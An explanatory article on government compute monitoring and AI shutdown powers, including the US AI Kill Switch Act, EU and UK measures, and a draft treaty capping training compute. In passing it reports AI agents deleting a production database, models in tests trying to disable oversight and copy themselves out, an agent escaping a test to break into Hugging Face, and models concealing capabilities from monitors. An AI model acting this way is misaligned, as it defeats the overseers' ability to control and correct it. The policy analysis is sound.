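# Government monitoring and shutdown powers over AI computing, and the objection that the risk has not been modelled

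## What governments would monitor and what they could switch off

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it ("compute" means processing power). Under it, a government monitors who holds AI chips and what they do with them. Some lawmakers and researchers also want governments to be able to order an AI system slowed, suspended or switched off. Supporters hope to prevent irreversible disasters. Opponents reply that nobody has modelled those disasters or weighed the drawbacks of the powers. A few parts of this are already law, mainly as limits on chip exports. Most of the rest has only been proposed in bills, draft treaties and research papers.

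### How an AI system uses computing power

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are in practice very long lists of numbers called weights. In a training run, developers repeatedly adjust these weights while the network processes text, images or other data. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates this total for each customer of a cloud company by multiplying a chip's peak speed, the share of that peak actually used, the running time in seconds and the number of chips. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran at 40% of peak for 30 days. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws and proposals.

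Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If a developer publishes the file, the model is "open-weight" and nobody can recall it.

Running a finished model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular services answer so many people that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international team of researchers, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute on each answer. A rule based only on the size of the initial training run doesn't account for these improvements.

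Large-scale training and inference both happen in data centres full of specialised chips. These are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing performance of one H100 chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had earlier counted 15 million, and The Decoder reported that those chips alone needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

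Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of this compute, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, rent most of their computing from cloud companies. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest goes to ranking advertisements, running open-weight models, generating video and biology work. A rule about leading AI developers would therefore affect quite different groups of people from a rule about AI chips.

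### Why regulators reach for the hardware

Chips are harder to move unnoticed than algorithms, which people can share in conversation, or model weights, which fit on a drive. Sastry and colleagues gave the field its standard argument, which is that large clusters are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply buyers, chips are countable, and very few firms make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

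Government control over AI computing may become less effective. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour using it to halt the most advanced AI work, but warn that better algorithms could sharply cut the compute that dangerous AI requires, and that more countries could learn to make their own chips.

### A ladder of powers

"Monitoring computers" can mean any of the first five powers below, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. The list runs roughly from least to most intrusive.

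1. Companies report what they are doing. Under an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, US developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to disclose where they were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
2. Cloud companies check who their customers are. In the scheme that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lays out, a provider would total each customer's FLOP from billing records and allocation logs, and send the figures twice a year to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. Providers would probably have to share information, because a customer could split one job among several of them.
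3. Someone checks where the chips are. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal outruns light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommend this method with physical inspections as a back-up.
4. Inspectors visit data centres, for instance to count the chips against a declared inventory. The usual precedent is nuclear inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.
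5. Officials examine stored files or private machines. An investigator might search a drive for a copy of a model that a court had ordered its owner to delete.
6. A government orders a company to stop a model that is already in use, as the Secretary of Homeland Security could do after a serious incident under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives.
7. A government forbids a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

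A government can take one of these powers without the others. To stop a chatbot that runs on its maker's own service, officials need to know where the company is, but they need very little information about chips. But a worldwide ban on large training runs is nearly impossible to enforce unless someone already knows where the chips are.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, shows that a government can require monitoring without requiring a shutdown power. It would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. Nvidia objected, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, replied that a clause prevents the Act from being read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The chips might not even have to send signals. Rehman (2026), in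 *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 includes periodic on-site audits among about four acceptable mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether to fold the bill into the annual defence act.

"Kill switch" can mean a circuit or program that disables a chip, or a legal order for a company to turn off its own service. Koopmanschap and Barten use the first sense in their tally of eight proposals for international agreements, and they find kill switches in four. Registries of chip locations appear in seven, as do on-site inspectors. Only two would have cloud companies check their customers' identities.

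### Large clusters and home computers

Most current proposals leave home computers and their drives alone. The US export controls of 2022 exempted consumer-grade chips such as those in gaming machines. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who runs a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and applies only to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected it to cover few firms. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues is much stricter and would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit is much more likely to affect a university laboratory or a small company than a household.

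Koopmanschap and Barten's tables have no entry for searching private machines either, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they excluded consumer chips from the start.

Critics worry less about these texts than about the further controls they could lead to. Scher and colleagues, who support controls, explain the mechanism best. They cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. In a little over eight years, on that trend, a model that now takes 10,000 chips to train would take one. They write that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and that watching data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose restricting research into better algorithms instead, which would also be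 intrusive. If the trend holds for eight years, which it may not, a government that had promised to watch only large clusters would have to choose between letting its limit lapse and monitoring smaller machines.

Montana has already legislated in response to that prospect. Its *Right to compute* law (2025) requires state restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The test is demanding but does not rule out restrictions, and a state statute cannot bind Congress. Gizmodo reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed in committee. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such protections, argues that people increasingly need access to computing to take a full part in economic and civic life.

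### Three questions and a flood wall

The debate mixes three questions that need separate answers: how likely a catastrophe is, whether a particular power would make it less likely, and whether that benefit would outweigh the power's drawbacks.

How dangerous AI is and whether a particular control is worth adopting are separate questions, though in practice people slide from one to the other. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely can still oppose chip tracking because they expect smugglers to evade it, and someone who thinks it very unlikely can support a reporting rule because reporting is a small burden. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. That is reason to worry, but it doesn't show that this halt would work. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, objected that a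 delay "would accomplish very little" and would damage national security, both of which could be true however large the danger is.

Flood defences show how regulators handle the same questions when they have good data. Suppose a town is considering a river wall, and its engineers start with a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) divides risk modelling into laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how large the harm is. Here the steps are that heavy rain falls upstream, the river overflows its banks and water enters the houses. Records suggest that such a flood happens once in 50 years and does $40 million of damage, an average loss of $800,000 a year. With the wall, the engineers expect such a flood once in 200 years, an average loss of $200,000 a year.

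The wall therefore saves $600,000 a year. A cost-benefit analysis compares that saving with everything the town gives up, also measured in dollars. The wall looks worthwhile if construction and upkeep come to $400,000 a year, but not if they come to $700,000. The town should also count the water that the wall pushes onto neighbours and any lives it saves, and it should price the alternatives. If a warning system would prevent half the damage for a tenth of the money, the wall should be judged on the additional damage it would prevent.

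The exercise is useful even if none of these numbers is certain, because an opponent can pick one, such as the 50 years, and explain why it is wrong.

A town can estimate its flood risk from decades of river levels, but there is no comparable record of advanced AI systems escaping human control, so estimates have to rest on expert judgement and long chains of assumptions. Calls for risk models come from people worried about AI as well as from sceptics. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* predicts that such models will become central to managing these dangers, and cites a call for detailed, quantified scenarios from Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who is worried about catastrophe.

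### The main positions

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide, and they expect the world to need it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, want a shutdown power in reserve while development continues. Moran said in a statement from Lieu's office that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly want to keep American chips out of China, a goal that doesn't depend on any view about whether AI could cause human extinction.

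Right-to-compute campaigners want strict legal limits on any control of privately owned machines. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society builds its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Cowen opposes a pause and has challenged those who fear catastrophe to model it.

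## The case for an emergency power to shut down AI systems

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can already switch them off. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it suspended two models for all users after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But no US rule requires developers to keep that ability, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Congress also hasn't named an official who may order a shutdown in an AI emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability and would name such an official. These provisions need separate arguments, because someone could support the requirement on companies but oppose letting a Cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

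### What supporters argue

Lieu (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, makes the fullest case in *AI is already too powerful*. He starts with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves instead of just answering questions. An agent can do harm without ill will. In April, one deleted a software company's entire production database while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. Lieu writes that a person sent out for milk with too little money comes home without milk, but an agent fixed on its goal has no such common sense. He expects guardrails to get harder to build as models get smarter. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, adds that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

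These examples are good evidence that AI systems sometimes evade controls, but weaker evidence that the government needs a shutdown power. A shutdown order helps only when a company could stop its model but either won't or is too slow. Of the cases Lieu describes, the June withdrawal fits this condition best, because Anthropic had released the models and officials thought the models' safeguards were inadequate.

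Lieu's best argument is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In June the government used an export-control directive, which he calls a "blunt trade instrument", with no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. If officials are going to shut down models anyway, rules about evidence and appeals protect the companies too. However, the bill amends only the Homeland Security Act, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls.

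Supporters also compare the power to existing controls on other dangerous products and machines. Lieu notes that factories, subways and jet skis have kill switches, and that federal agencies order recalls of contaminated food and defective cars. The jet ski comparison supports only the duty on companies, not a government shutdown power, because the rider controls the switch. Product recalls are a better precedent for a government order, but recall law often gives the company more chance to respond. The food-recall statute, for instance, requires the Food and Drug Administration to let the company recall the food voluntarily before ordering a recall, and to offer an informal hearing within two days of any order.

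Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument, that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible, but it also gives companies a reason to build good off switches without a law. Beall, who wants American AI to accelerate, supports the same bill as Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. Leahy sees the bill as a first step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction.

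Lieu and his office cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The figure covers only the duty on companies, so it doesn't show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. Neither Lieu's article nor the endorsements include an estimate of how often officials would need such an order, or how much harm a mistaken one would do.

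### Who would have to comply

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, a little under the usual threshold of 10²⁶. The bill counts compute used to develop the system, which might include experiments as well as the final training run. Because the bill's threshold is in dollars, it will correspond to more FLOP each year as computing gets cheaper.

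The duties apply to any company that operates such a system, or builds it into something else, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. The $500 million in revenue, which can include affiliates' earnings, must have come from the technology in the previous calendar year. A model released this spring earned nothing last year, so on a literal reading the newest and most powerful model could be exempt from the law for months. A regulator would probably try to count the company's earlier models as the same technology.

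The Secretary could also fix the problem by issuing a rule. The bill would require the Secretary, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It lists factors for the Secretary to consider, including the burden on small businesses and the relevance of a company's work to national security. The updates could change the dollar figures and extend the law to many more companies without another vote in Congress. The annual updates must respect the exemption for non-commercial use, which is in a separate clause.

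The bill mostly doesn't cover open-weight models. Lieu confirmed this in a CNBC interview, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and called them "a difficult problem" because users can change them as they please. A large company that sold access to an open-weight model on its own servers could still meet the bill's definition, but it could switch off only its own copy.

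### What companies would have to be able to do

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut the whole system down. The company would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that it or the Secretary identifies as risky. The risk can be a serious incident, but it can also be a violation of any law or of the company's own terms of service, which is a much lower bar than catastrophe. An emergency order may include any of these measures, so a Secretary could respond to a real incident by ordering a company to suspend people for suspected breaches of its terms, provided the suspensions were proportionate to the incident.

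The list does not include training, which matches what Lieu told CNBC: "We don't slow down how they build their models." A company could therefore obey a shutdown order and keep training the next version.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of responses to credible evidence that an incident may be coming. The first would be throttling, in which the company slows the model's output, restricts access or gives the model less compute. Further steps include disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving anything that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last step matters most to users such as a hospital that has built its scheduling around a model.

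In publicity for the bill, Lieu describes its response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The text tells the Secretary to consider such a system and requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but it doesn't require the Secretary to try anything milder first. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat that duty for issuing an order.

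### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system behaves in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
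4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, and disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context".

Only the second requires any damage to have occurred. This is sensible, because if a model is evading its monitors, waiting until people have died might be the worst policy. But somebody has to establish that the model is evading them, and some versions of that claim are much easier to check than others.

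Concealed actions are the easiest to prove. Investigators can compare a model's own report with the server logs, and a file transfer that appears in the logs but not in the report is solid evidence. To prove a concealed capability, they would have to show that the model can do better than it did under observation. They could run the same task many times under different conditions, but a gap in the scores might also come from unclear instructions or chance. Intentions are the hardest to prove, and the bill doesn't define the word. Investigators can read the text in which a model works through a problem, or examine its internal activity, but either way they have to infer the intention.

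Unintended goals raise a similar problem. The operator of the agent that deleted the database presumably wanted the login problem fixed but objected to the method. A lawyer could say the agent pursued an intended goal badly, or that it pursued an unintended goal of deleting data. The bill's examples help where they describe events that leave records, such as access to weights. The phrase "another high-stakes context" helps much less, because many ordinary software failures happen in such contexts.

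The company would hold most of the evidence. It has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and its specific duty to preserve the model's weights and activity records begins only when it receives an order. The Secretary can issue subpoenas and open an investigation before then, but in a fast-moving emergency would often depend on what the company or a victim chose to disclose. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding, though it requires consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Requiring written findings from independent technical experts would make the decision easier to check but somewhat slower.

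Anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing" does not count as grounds for a shutdown order. Without this exclusion, a company that looked for dangerous behaviour would risk a shutdown each time it found some. But the exclusion also means that the tests Chaudhry cites could not trigger an order.

The emergency power might not have applied to either of the events that prompted it. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the June withdrawal and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. One could reply that the test ended once the model escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The June case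 looks harder to fit in, because researchers had found a way round a model's safeguards, which is a reason to fear an incident but probably isn't one of the four incidents listed.

### From the order to the appeal

After the Secretary issues an order, the company must, as soon as practicable, carry out the required measures, preserve the model weights and activity records, tell users and operators where possible how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through audits, remote data, on-site inspections or other forensic review.

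The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary, who ordered the shutdown, to reconsider. The petition does not suspend the order. If the company files at the last minute, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and the petition fails if no decision comes by then. A model could therefore be offline for a week before the company exhausts this appeal.

The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order. US appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, and nothing in the bill removes that power, but the company would have to persuade the judges. The bill gives these routes only to the company, not to customers who lose a service they depend on. An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for when the Secretary must lift it. The Secretary must report to Congress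 on each order but has no deadline for doing so.

Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order carries up to $20 million a day, in each case after notice and a hearing. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days are exempt. How strongly the fines deter a company depends on its revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day and could not defy an order for long. One with $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so a complete shutdown would cost it more in lost sales than the maximum fine. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably deter a company of that size more than the fine.

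### Who must be convinced, and when

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required companies to be able to shut down AI systems, but it gave no minister the power to order a shutdown. Before training a model that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers' work. The state attorney general could have gone to court over violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its author, Scott Wiener, later proposed one based on published safety policies and incident reports, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) describes.

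The European Union already has a recall power. Article 93 of its AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission does not have to find that an incident has occurred. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million, equal to 30 days of the maximum American penalty.

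A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would require much more of the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft goes further than Lieu's bill in one respect, because the government could act before anything had happened. But a judge would examine the evidence before the model went offline, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act a judge would do so afterwards, if at all.

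Whether a court should review a shutdown before or after it happens depends on which mistake is worse. Earlier review spares users days without a service if the alarm is false, but it could use up the time needed to prevent harm if the alarm is real. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, so the delay might be only hours. The government would still need evidence to seek an order, though, and gathering it may take longer than the court process if the model hides its behaviour.

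### The British amendment

British MPs have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed regulations that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents, sponsored the clause, and it was listed for debate in the Commons on 16 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

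The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. This test is stricter than Lieu's list, under which concealment is enough. But a shutdown could affect much more than the AI system involved, since a data centre may host thousands of customers unconnected to the emergency.

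Sobel's clause also has safeguards that Lieu's bill lacks. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would hold regular emergency exercises and complete a review before restarting. If officials intervened directly to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

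The government would publish a report every six months on the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, the campaign that worked with Sobel on the clause, presents this as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. The term appears only in the reporting duty and has no bearing on when a minister may act. The reports could still be useful, because a good one would explain how an emergency might come about, which is the first half of a risk model. None of the other designs requires the government to publish this regularly.

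Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea in the House of Lords and called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, the government reasoned, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a repost of a BBC report. That is a fair objection when the model runs in Virginia, but it has less force when a model running in a British data centre is attacking a British power company, which is roughly the case Sobel's clause describes.

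Ministers have since moved some way towards the supporters' position. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, the AI minister said the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm and was considering how to identify and report near misses. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

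The government had also proposed a power that could do part of the same job. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government clause that would let ministers direct operators of essential services, and certain other businesses, to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to disable them. Ministers would need to consider that a national-security risk "arises or could arise", and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. The clause doesn't mention AI, but its wording is wide enough to include an AI service. Because the direction would go to the customer, a minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect a foreign model without having any power over the developer, which partly answers the government's own objection. The power would not stop a model attacking from outside. Martin reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats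 from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) that the bill was still awaiting a major vote in mid-November.

### Prospects in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu would be in a good position to do so, since Democrats will control the next House and elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post there, on 18 November.

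The fate of a federal shutdown power may depend on a wider argument about state laws. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers oversight of advanced AI developers. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would not block a federal shutdown power, but it creates a political difficulty because Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling on what states may require. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. That is close to what Lieu wants, but the new bill text had not appeared by the end of the month, and Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

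## The case for monitoring chips and large training runs

The AI Kill Switch Act would help only if officials learned of an incident in time and the company could still stop its model. Supporters of monitoring think a government can't count on either.

To order a shutdown, a government has to know who is running the model. That is easy when a well-known company sells access to it. But Lieu's bill doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and a government can't send an order to a secret project it hasn't found. Chips are the most practical thing to look for. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, points out that inspectors can measure compute from the chips' speed, memory and connections to one another.

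The other worry is timing, because a model that could copy itself to other computers might be out of reach before anyone decided to switch it off. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. Once such a system exists, they argue, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They also expect delay to make monitoring harder, as chips spread to more owners and governments see reasons to build secret data centres. They doubt that any large secret data centres exist yet.

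This argument is strong if a model could become able to resist shutdown without much warning, and weaker if abilities grow gradually enough for developers to notice trouble in a less capable version and stop there. Scher and colleagues reply that the field cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so any limit should sit well below the likely danger point. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also means nobody can say how much of what the limit forbids would have been harmful.

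### From the vulnerable world to the draft treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument for monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most do more good than harm, but a black ball is an invention that would by default destroy the civilisation that made it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from simple materials. Arresting people afterwards would be no use, so Bostrom concluded that such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. He sketched a system in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, but he did not recommend it and discussed how a tyrant could abuse it.

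Unlike a home-made bomb, advanced AI currently requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. As long as this remains true, a government can monitor the chips instead of people.

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI), track every GPU sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the institute published a draft treaty that turns much of this into definitions, deadlines and inspection rules.

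### What the treaty would ban

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that nearly every other country would join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A deal between only the two countries would probably hold for a couple of years, until somebody else caught up. The two governments would form an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. Under the council, a technical body would write and update the detailed rules.

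The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the treaty limits compute instead and presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

| Activity | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | About a week on 16 H100s |
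| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Up to two years on 16 H100s |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | A tenth of the limit for a new model |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at monitored sites | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

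To get approval for a mid-sized run, a developer would hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP it would use. An American and a Chinese inspector would check on site that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Both would have to agree in writing, so a mid-sized run in Texas would normally need a Chinese official's signature. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

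These limits are very low. American laws and bills typically start at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times higher, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms, which produce more capable models with the same compute. Part of that margin has gone, because algorithms have improved since August 2025, the date of the models they used as a guide. If efficiency triples each year, as in the trend they cite, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would produce a model as capable as a run of 4 × 10²⁴ did in August 2025.

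The stricter limit on further training deals with models that people have already downloaded. A treaty could not recall those files, but it could stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Someone with 16 H100s could reach the lowest training threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the level at which training is banned, so small unmonitored clusters are fairly safe. A lower limit would be safer still, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

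### How inspectors would check

Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit on its territory, bring it into a declared site and register the chips by type, number and, where possible, serial number. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Officials would search sales records and electricity data, interview data-centre technicians, protect whistleblowers and draw on intelligence agencies.

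Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so inspectors might well miss a cluster that could break the ban. A run just over the limit would probably be harmless because of the margin, but the same cluster could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten months.

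Some plans would track only new chips, assuming that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. Epoch AI counted 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If governments lost track of 1% of them, 200,000 would be missing.

Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factories that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and sale until the chips were installed at a declared site. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and sellers would normally have to refuse buyers in countries outside the treaty. The Council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a stockpile, leave the treaty and race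 ahead. The factory checks have a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor former missile plants from outside for 13 years, weighing large vehicles as they left and X-raying some of them.

At the declared sites, inspectors would need to tell training from inference, which is running a model that has already been trained. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates, which takes much faster connections than inference does. One safeguard is therefore to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough to run an existing model but too slow to train a large new one. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

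The scheme works best if training is the main danger. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it wasn't obvious existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, but a year later other researchers were drafting rules for companies that use AI to automate AI research. If a model can design its successor, inspectors have to know what it is being used for as well as whether it is being trained. Scher and colleagues warn that checking this could become much harder or impossible as models improve.

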